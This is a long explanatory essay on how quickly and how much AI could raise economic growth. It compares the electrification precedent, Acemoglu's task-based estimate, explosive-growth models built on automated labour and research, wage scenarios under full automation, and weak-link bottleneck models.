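The main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Power needs determined the layout, and *What Will the “Electrification” of AI Look Like?*, which draws on the economist Avi Goldfarb, explains that the machines that used the most power stood closest to the engine.

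When factories began to switch to electricity, their owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. This could save some fuel, but the machines stayed where they were and people worked as before.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order the work followed. Workers could stop one machine without stopping the others. New buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, since their ceilings didn't have to carry heavy shafts. But owners had to rebuild factories that still worked, and managers had to learn a new way of running them. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, yet it took until 1925 for more than half of American factories and homes to have electricity.

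Steam had taken even longer to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830. According to the IMF, this was because the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity by much.

A firm that uses AI to write the same reports for the same meetings is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. The firm would gain more by working out which reports and meetings it still needs, but managers would have to redesign the work and employees would have to accept the changes.

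The precedent is better evidence that there will be a delay than of how long it will last. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, puts electrification at 40 years and computerisation at 20. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and AI has some clear advantages over electricity. Electrification required power stations, cables and new buildings, while most offices can already reach an AI model through the internet.

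### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

AI can do some of the work of introducing AI, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Shenk suggests that AI might speed up its own adoption by automating compliance and streamlining regulatory approvals. It can also write the software that connects a model to a firm's records. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed how much code people still had to write by hand to turn a model into a product. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, replies that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has written about 90 per cent of its own code.

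Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important obstacles lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems cannot remove them. An AI model might draft an application to a medical regulator in minutes, but the regulator would still want evidence from patients. This is a good answer for medicine and air traffic control, but a weaker one for connecting systems and retraining staff, much of which is office work that AI could help with. A small advertising agency doesn't need anyone's permission to reorganise itself. AI will therefore probably spread much faster through some industries than others, and its average speed will depend on how much of the economy needs permission to change.

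Slow adoption might also hold back invention. Narayanan says in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life* notes that the essay assumes this will hold in many other fields. It also gives an example of a problem that field trials can reveal, in which Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. But recent models have learned a good deal of mathematics and programming without needing customers, by working on problems whose answers a computer can check. Narayanan himself says that AI is much better at tasks with checkable results. Slow adoption may therefore delay AI that can manage a sales team but do little to delay AI that can prove theorems.

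Workplaces might also need less reorganisation to adopt a general agent than they did to adopt earlier machines. The agent could use the email, spreadsheets and forms that an office already has, much as a new employee would. *AI is Not Normal Technology* therefore compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread over years rather than decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that agents could replace workers without careful testing and changes to the workflow. Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without human supervision. A firm could therefore let a general agent draft routine letters by itself, but somebody would have to supervise the agent if it handled large payments.

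Electrification supports this case less than it first appears to. Replacing a steam engine with a motor gained little partly because power was a small part of a factory's costs. Wages are a much larger cost in most businesses, so an AI agent that could reliably do a salaried job for less than the salary would save a firm money even if the firm redesigned nothing. This objection succeeds if agents become reliable and cheap enough, but so far Narayanan's evidence on reliability counts against it.

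The debate over how quickly AI will have large effects is about more than its abilities. Narayanan thinks that existing AI could already transform the economy, but he expects the change to take decades. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the debate comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. If AI lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves using it and add the recordings to the training data. This is a plausible way to fill gaps in ability, but a machine that diagnoses patients better than a doctor might still have no authority to prescribe anything.

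### Whether "normal" is the right word

Some critics also object that "normal" is an odd word for a technology that might one day run companies. Narayanan responds that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would already be dystopian, even if the AI had the right goals, and he wants governments to prevent it. This is consistent with the original essay, which presents "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. But the response is weak as a prediction, because if companies run by AI made higher profits, their competitors would want to copy them, and the outcome would depend on whether governments passed and enforced the right laws.

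*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that slow adoption is evidence about institutions but only weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. A change can take 50 years and still be unlike any earlier one. However, the paper concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It therefore gives little reason to expect fast economic effects, even if it is right that "normal" is the wrong word for AI.

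Someone can accept the economic argument without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can keep AI under control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that the claim about slow labour-market effects depends on the speed of diffusion, and they defend their views on misuse with different arguments. For example, a hospital's slow procurement process would not stop a criminal who already had access to a dangerous model.

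### Acemoglu's calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor give a timescale but no estimate of how much output AI will add. The best-known small estimate comes from Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used a task-based model, which treats production as many tasks that either people or machines can do.

The principle behind the calculation is simple. If a task accounts for 1 per cent of GDP and its cost falls by a tenth, the economy can produce what it did before with about 0.1 per cent fewer resources. Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 0.1 per cent. To estimate the effect of AI on the whole economy, one needs to know how many tasks it affects and how much it saves on each:

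TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of the costs

An exposed task is one that AI could do or help with. It is worth automating only if AI would do it for less than people charge. The last term is included because AI saves labour in this model, but firms also pay for buildings and equipment.

The MIT Stone Center lists Acemoglu's inputs as 20 per cent, 23 per cent, 27 per cent and 53.5 per cent. The calculation then goes as follows:

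1. AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 per cent of the economy.
2. It reduces the cost of those tasks by 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4 per cent.
3. TFP rises by 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years.

This is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Shenk gives the ten-year total as 0.71 per cent, and both figures round to 0.7. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year grows that much in about four months, so after a decade AI would have put it about four months ahead of where it would have been without AI. GDP would rise by somewhat more than TFP, because firms would also invest in new equipment.

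Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent may be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from easy tasks and AI will probably save less on hard ones. Allowing for this lowers his estimate further. Shenk explains that an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has an objective measure of success and a simple connection between actions and results. Hard tasks include hiring the right person, teaching a class of teenagers and working out why a patient has a cough. It is difficult to tell whether someone has done these well, so AI can imitate average human behaviour but has trouble learning to do better. Acemoglu expects workers to move from easy tasks to hard ones, where AI contributes little.

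The economist Anton Korinek thinks instead that difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI will gradually master harder tasks. Recent results in mathematics partly support this view. A proof has an objective measure of success, but the connection between the steps a mathematician tries and the result is complicated. AI has still become very good at finding proofs, so an objective measure of success may be enough for AI to do well. Teaching and hiring don't have such a measure, so Acemoglu's distinction is still plausible for them.

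### The same formula with Aghion and Bunel's inputs

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are all larger, and their result is about ten times as high.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
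| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

Aghion and Bunel's calculation is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the total. If Acemoglu adopted only their figure for exposed tasks, his estimate would rise from 0.66 to 2.0 per cent. If he also adopted their figure for the share worth automating, it would reach 4.3 per cent. Together, these two inputs account for a factor of about 6.5. Most of the remaining gap comes from the saving on each task, and very little from labour's share.

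Even the higher estimate is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. An extra 0.68 percentage points a year would raise growth from 2 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, which would be a very large benefit from a single technology but not explosive growth.

### How the inputs look in 2026

Exposure is the input that is most out of date. Acemoglu's 20 per cent reflected judgements about the language models of 2023, which could produce text but could not do much with it. The models of 2026 can operate a computer, write and test software and do expert mathematics, so Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent now looks like a more reasonable estimate of the share of tasks that AI could at least help with. Some economists still use the lower figure, though, including Korinek and colleagues, who assume in their most cautious scenario that AI will affect only 20 per cent of tasks by 2030, according to the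 MIT Stone Center.

The share of tasks worth automating is harder to judge. Acemoglu took his 23 per cent from research on computer vision, where firms often had to pay for custom systems. A general language model spreads its development cost over millions of users, so the old figure is a poor guide today. The right figure could still be below 50 per cent, because checking an unreliable agent's work can cost as much as the automation saves, and Narayanan's results suggest that reliability has improved slowly.

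Acemoglu based the 27 per cent saving on early experiments with tasks such as writing and customer support. AI now saves far more on some tasks, but the saving on a task can overstate the saving on a whole job. Narayanan estimates that even before AI, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it, and he thinks AI isn't reducing that part. If he is right, even free and perfect code would cut the labour cost of software by only about a third, not much more than Acemoglu assumed. Critics could fairly reply that AI already does some testing and maintenance. Labour's share of costs depends little on what AI can do, so better models give no direct reason to change that figure.

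The clearest correction to Acemoglu's estimate is to replace the exposure figure. That change alone triples the estimate to 2.0 per cent over ten years, or 0.2 percentage points a year, which is still small. To get close to Aghion and Bunel's result, one must also assume that about half of the exposed tasks are worth automating, and neither benchmark scores nor exam results can establish that.

It is unclear whether Acemoglu would now change the inputs. The MIT Stone Center, which he co-directs, still listed his 2024 figures when it updated its comparison in November 2026. This suggests that he has not published a replacement, though he might choose different numbers today.

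Changing the inputs could not make the formula predict explosive growth. If AI could do every task in the economy for nothing, the first three inputs would all be 100 per cent. With Acemoglu's figure for labour's share, productivity would then rise by 53.5 per cent over ten years, or about 4.4 per cent a year. The formula gives a figure far too low for an economy in which labour is free because it is an approximation for small changes. It adds up savings on the tasks people do now and leaves out new products and any acceleration of research. Those who expect AI to multiply growth tenfold therefore reject the formula as well as Acemoglu's inputs.

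## The case that general AI would transform economic growth

Acemoglu's formula takes the number of workers and the pace of invention as given. People who expect explosive growth think general AI would change both. An economy could build AI workers the way it now builds factories, and some of those workers could do research that makes the next ones better or cheaper.

### From ultraintelligent machines to growth models

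*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Global Priorities Institute, 2021) reports that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labour. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

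Good's argument has a gap, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rose faster than the machines' ability, progress would slow down instead of exploding. Good was also writing about intelligence, and economic growth requires physical inputs such as steel, electricity and factory sites, however brilliant the designer.

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson put machine intelligence into a standard growth model. According to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, output in the model grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machines take over most jobs and by roughly 40 per cent afterwards, about as fast as computers improve. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output, which has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, could grow by 30 per cent a year.

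### Workers that investment can buy

Today an economy cannot keep growing by investment alone. Suppose a country doubles its machines and buildings but has no more workers than before. If capital receives a third of national income, output in a standard growth model rises by only 26 per cent (2^(1/3) = 1.26), because there are too few people to run the extra machines. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. It eventually stops growth because capital wears out and someone has to replace it:

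growth of capital = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose a country invests 25 per cent of its output, its capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out each year, which is called depreciation. Capital then grows by 0.25 / 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2.1 per cent a year. If the country doubled its capital without adding workers, each unit of capital would produce 37 per cent less. The same rate of investment would no longer cover depreciation, and the capital stock would shrink by about 0.5 per cent a year. Rich countries have avoided this because new technology keeps making each worker more productive.

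In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of the survey that mentions Simon, Trammell and Korinek (2023) work out what would happen if machines could do all the work. Investment can add machines but cannot add people, which is why returns to capital diminish now. If machines needed no workers, doubling the machines would double output, as doubling both machines and workers does today. Returns to capital would no longer diminish, so the country in the example could grow by 2.1 per cent a year indefinitely without inventing anything. Its economy would work very differently, but its growth rate would be no higher than today's.

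Growth speeds up if each unit of capital also produces more. If output per unit of capital doubles, annual growth becomes 0.25 × 2 / 3.5 − 0.05, or about 9.3 per cent. Growth more than quadruples because depreciation is still only 5 per cent. Reaching 30 per cent would take roughly a fivefold rise in output per unit of capital. Some rise is plausible, since a lot of equipment now stands idle when its operators go home. But replacing people would not make growth explode unless the machines were also cheap compared with what they produce.

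AI systems don't have to replace people perfectly to transform growth. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When it is below one, each input is essential, and most estimates for capital and labour are at or below one today. Trammell and Korinek show that if AI raised this elasticity above one across the economy, accumulating capital could drive growth without more workers, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

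AI might not have to keep improving, because rising wages make machines more attractive. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $500,000 a year and a worker costs $80,000. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year and the machine's price never changes, the machine becomes worth buying after about 93 years. If its price also halves every five years, that falls to about 12 years. Trammell and Korinek therefore think rapid growth is likely at some point, provided that people can build such machines at all. This is a good reason to take full automation seriously, but it doesn't help much in predicting when it will happen.

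### How cheap an AI worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu put a price on this. In one of their models, technology never improves and the economy divides its investment between AI workers and ordinary capital. Output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. To estimate the cost, they assumed that software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which may perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing came to about $15,000 per worker. The condition then holds if the economy invests at least 20 per cent of its output, as many rich countries have done.

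The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the true figure is 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But falling prices could make up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years for the price of computing, which would cut costs tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the required investment rises from 20 to 40 per cent if 30 per cent of the equipment wears out each year. So explosive growth looks possible at believable prices, but those prices are too uncertain to tell from the model how likely it is.

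They also consider what happens if people still have to do some of the work. Let *f* be the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do cheaply and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the automated tasks become almost free, output is eventually multiplied by

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

With f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Part of the increase comes from people moving out of the automated tasks, which leaves ten times as many workers on each remaining task. The rest comes from the abundance of what machines make, which partly compensates for the scarcity of what people make. A hundredfold increase would mean growth of about 36 per cent a year if spread over 15 years, or 16.6 per cent if spread over 30.

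They acknowledge that this is the weakest of their arguments for explosive growth. Nobody knows what *f* will be, and "almost free" is a strong assumption. If AI never added more than nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Economists who expect slower gains focus on the tasks that people still have to do, which they call weak links.

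### Ideas that help to produce ideas

Growth could also speed up because AI does research. This part of the argument is the economic version of Good's, and it can be written as an idea production function:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

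What matters most is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each 1 per cent increase in research effort supports an increase of *r* per cent in technology. While people do the research, the number of researchers ultimately depends on the population, which doesn't grow faster just because technology improves. If machines do it, better technology can pay for more research:

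1. Technology improves by 1 per cent, so the economy can produce 1 per cent more with the same inputs.
2. People invest some of the extra output, and the new capital raises output again. Once capital has caught up, output is 1/(1 − α) per cent higher, where α is the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more capital.
3. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on automated research, research effort also rises by 1/(1 − α) per cent.
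4. The extra research supports a further improvement in technology of r/(1 − α) per cent.

If r/(1 − α) is greater than one, or equivalently α + r > 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates without limit. If the sum is below one, the rounds shrink and the process fades. This condition shows how much harder ideas can get before progress stops accelerating, which Good's argument left out.

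Trammell and Korinek report that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated *r* for the American economy at about one-third. Research effort must therefore grow by about 3 per cent for each 1 per cent of technological progress. The effect of automation then depends on how far it raises α:

| Output gained from 1% more capital (α) | Size of the next round for each 1% of progress, if r = 1/3 | Result |
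|---|---|---|
| 0.33%, as today | 0.5% | Fades |
| 0.67% | 1% | Steady growth |
| 0.80% | 1.7% | Accelerates |
| 0.95% | 6.7% | Accelerates rapidly |

Growth can accelerate without limit even though ideas are getting harder to find, but only if machines also take over a large part of production. In the model, output becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as a prediction that growth will keep speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

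### Falling research productivity

The need for ever more researchers is a serious problem for the view that automating research would be enough by itself. That would require *r* to be above two-thirds with α at its present level, or above one if labour is harder to replace in production than the table assumes. Bloom's estimate is far below both figures. Using that estimate, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone raises long-run technology growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

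Growth could still be fast for a while. If software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. The combined capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. A temporary surge in research might also help people automate production, which would make the acceleration last.

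Research done by AI may also be more productive than the historical average suggests. As research has expanded, universities and firms may have had to hire less able people, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Correcting for this raises the estimate of *r* to about three-fifths, which still isn't enough. But *r* varies widely between fields. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them, which implies an *r* of about five. For AI software the estimate is above one. Research by AI in these two fields would improve AI itself. Both estimates are too high, however, if chips and software also benefited from advances elsewhere.

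Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes three ways AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips and producing more chips. Forethought gives rough odds of 50, 65 and 80 per cent, respectively, that each would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating AI progress. Better software has the lowest odds but could take effect soonest, because it doesn't require building new factories. These odds are for progress in AI, however, and an economy can have rapidly improving AI without growing rapidly.

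In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years.

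Anton Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the scenarios to 2030 that reach 15 per cent growth in the extreme case. Even in that case, Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030. The two findings differ because, in the model behind the scenarios, physical tasks hold research back, and the model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. Korinek and colleagues therefore describe their productivity figure as a likely lower bound.

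Which model is closer to the truth depends on what research needs besides thinking. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) reduces AI's effect on a research field to three factors: the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. For example, a million virtual biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Some knowledge also comes only from making and using things, so it may accumulate no faster than the economy grows. Rapid invention could also discourage investment in research, because a company profits from a discovery only until somebody makes a better one.

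Falling research productivity therefore rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which automating science in a few laboratories makes growth explode whatever happens elsewhere. The argument could still hold if machines also did most of the production. Software is the hardest case to judge, because the estimates favour acceleration but come from a period when people did the research.

### What supporters predict

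People in the AI industry tend to predict faster growth than most economists do. Moll and Imas collect several of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that annual growth could reach 30 per cent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year in the 2030s.

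Growth in Amodei's range would multiply output by between 2.6 and 4 in ten years, though it is not explosive growth as Davidson defines it. In the example above, output per unit of capital would have to rise between 2.1 and 2.8 times. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* reported in January 2026 that Amodei foresaw very high growth together with very high unemployment and greater inequality.

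His colleague Jack Clark told an audience in Bangkok in October that AI would bring much faster change in every field, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). Anthropic sells AI, so its leaders have an interest in such forecasts. The company's scenarios to 2030 are more cautious. *What will our economic future look like?* explains that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and rapid adoption for knowledge work.

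Researchers who have studied the models are usually less confident than the people who run the laboratories. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They report that Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

The best-known growth figure for AGI itself comes from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. Once they can do every human task, the economy settles into growth of 18 per cent a year.

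That 18 per cent depends heavily on how much people save. Each unit of capital in the fully automated economy produces 0.5 units of output a year, and 10 per cent of the capital wears out annually. Korinek and Suh's formula implies that people save 56 per cent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.18. If they saved 25 per cent, growth would be only 2.5 per cent. A high return on capital is a good reason to save more, but people who know they will be much richer in ten years also have a reason to spend now. The model shows that an automated economy could grow very fast if its owners reinvested most of what it produced, which they might not do.

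### Wages before and after full automation

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, which differ in how quickly machines take over human tasks and in whether any tasks remain.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
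| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages rise at first because automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. When machines do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, where their work is combined with plentiful machine output. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the ones that are left. Eventually those tasks can't employ everyone, and some people have to do tasks that machines can also do. Competition then pulls everyone's wage down to what a firm would pay for a machine to do the same work. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, the wage ends up at a little over a third of its starting level.

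Wages can therefore collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do. Investment pushes wages back up, because more machines make workers scarce again. If harder tasks never run out, the simulations' parameters imply that wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and stop growing if that rate exceeds 18 per cent. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also concludes that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

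Trammell and Korinek are less sure about the collapse. They regard the initial rise in wages as robust, but show that another model could fit the same data and give a different wage after full automation. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages could rise rapidly even as the labour share falls. For example, if output grows a hundredfold while the labour share falls from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages rise tenfold. But wages can fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes and land or minerals are scarce.

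Society could also choose to keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and cite priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even once machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers a great deal, though the economy would give up a growing fraction of its potential output.

### Land and energy

Investment can add machines but not fixed inputs such as land and minerals. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh find that a fixed input can eventually halt growth and worsen the fall in wages. How soon this happens depends on how important the input is and whether technology keeps improving.

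Natural resources now account for less than 5 per cent of income. Suppose their share stays at 5 per cent, machines do all the work and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek show that steady growth is then the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income going to fixed inputs, or 1 / 0.05 = 20 per cent a year. That is more than ten times the 1.5 per cent that the same technological progress yields when labour is also fixed and capital receives a third of income.

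The 5 per cent share may not last. If machines multiply and nothing can replace the land or energy they need, those inputs become scarce and take a growing share of income, until they limit output almost completely. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, noting that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface.

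Explosive growth would quickly use up even a margin that large. If energy use rose by 30 per cent a year, it would match all of that sunlight in about 33 years, though an economy could also learn to produce more with less energy, as rich countries have done. Resource limits therefore don't rule out explosive growth, but they are a strong reason to think it would not last for many decades.

### Regulation

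Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting the training of large models, keeping AI out of hospitals and courtrooms, or limiting the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu take this seriously because training advanced AI has required huge amounts of computing, which is hard to hide. They still think regulation is unlikely to stop explosive growth. The gains would give governments a strong reason to allow AI, and military rivals would fear falling behind. Better algorithms would also make training cheaper, so a lasting ban would need more and more surveillance.

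Their historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints despite bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. England eventually repealed the bans. The comparison works for the spread of AI between countries but is less convincing for its use within one, because a government that cannot stop people from copying a model can still forbid hospitals to use it.

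Rules of that kind would have to be nearly universal to hold down world growth for long. Suppose a country with 5 per cent of world output lets machines do everything and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2 per cent. World growth would rise from 3.4 per cent at first to about 12 per cent after ten years, because the permissive country would account for a much larger share of world output. Other governments would have seen this by then, so regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, unless the major powers agree to prevent it and keep to the agreement.

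### The long record of steady growth

Output per person in the leading economies kept growing at about 2 per cent a year through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, so one might expect AI only to continue that trend.

Davidson answers with a theory that explains both the steady growth since the nineteenth century and the acceleration before it. For most of history, people had more children when they had more food. Larger populations came up with more ideas, which helped them produce more food, and growth slowly accelerated. Labour, capital and technology all increased with output. Then, in the demographic transition, richer families began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer led to a larger population. If AI can do the work of people, extra output could once again increase the number of workers, and this would take much less time than raising children.

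On this theory, computers left growth unchanged because they still needed people to work with them. No earlier technology could replace people in every task, so 150 years of steady growth would be weak evidence about the effects of one that could. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the theory explains why long-run growth has never been much faster than the fastest population growth, about 3 per cent a year.

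The evidence about the distant past is poor because estimates of output thousands of years ago are partly guesswork. Economists who think institutions matter more than population can explain the same acceleration differently. Even if the theory is right, it only applies once AI can do nearly everything people do. A technology that does most tasks but needs people for the rest might raise growth by no more than electricity did.

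The warning signs have also not appeared so far. When Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in September 2025, capital and labour were still complements, growth was not accelerating, and the share of investment going to computers was not rising sharply. They caution that an acceleration that began with automated research might give little warning in such figures. This version of the theory is therefore hard to rule out, but current economic data do not support it.

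## The case for large gains that arrive slowly

Full automation makes growth explode in many of these models, but automating nearly everything may do far less, because the tasks that still need people can hold back the rest. Economists who take this view expect AI to make people much richer, though not soon. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. It stresses that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth, but accepts that growth could still explode if AI took over all of production and research.

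Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), have since quantified the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimated how much of America's past growth came from automation and used the answer to simulate the future. Charles Jones also helped write the scenarios in which growth could reach 15 per cent a year by 2030, so he does not rule out fast growth.

### Why every task is a weak link

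Jones and Tonetti treat the economy's output, Y, as a combination of many tasks:

Y = (Σ a_i × Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y_i is the quantity of task *i* that gets done, a_i is its weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so a task done in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the sum. A task that hardly gets done makes the sum huge, which makes output tiny because the outer exponent is also negative. Each task is therefore an essential "weak link" that limits total output however productive the others become.

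The arithmetic is easiest with σ = 0.5, which makes the inner exponent −1. Suppose a company spends half its money on designing houses and half on building them. Its output is 1/(0.5/design + 0.5/building), which equals 1 if both quantities start at 1. If AI multiplies design by 10 and building stays the same, output rises to about 1.8. Multiplying design by 1,000 raises output to just under 2, which is the limit unless building also increases.

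The same reasoning works for a whole economy. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of tasks that used to account for a share *s* of GDP, while the inputs to all other tasks stay as they were. The terms for the unlimited tasks drop out of the sum. In a competitive market each task's share of the sum equals its share of spending, so 1 − s of the sum remains, and output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

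With σ = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1 − s).

| Tasks with unlimited output | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| A larger group of tasks | 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

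Unlimited free software would thus produce a one-time increase in GDP of about 2 per cent. The figure for cognitive work assumes that labour receives two-thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for work that can be done remotely on a computer. Even with σ = 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only 50 per cent larger.

The tenfold gain in the last row is smaller than Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold one because their calculation moves everyone into the remaining tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti's keeps the staffing of those tasks unchanged. The actual gain would probably fall between the two, because some displaced office workers would retrain as electricians or nurses and others would not. If all the displaced workers moved and did the new work as well as the people already there, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 48 per cent with σ = 0.3, instead of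 just under 20 per cent.

The gains also depend heavily on σ, for which Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates should be higher than σ, because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks.

A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of private-business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about ordinary computers, which need people to work alongside them, but weaker evidence about AI that could also do those people's tasks.

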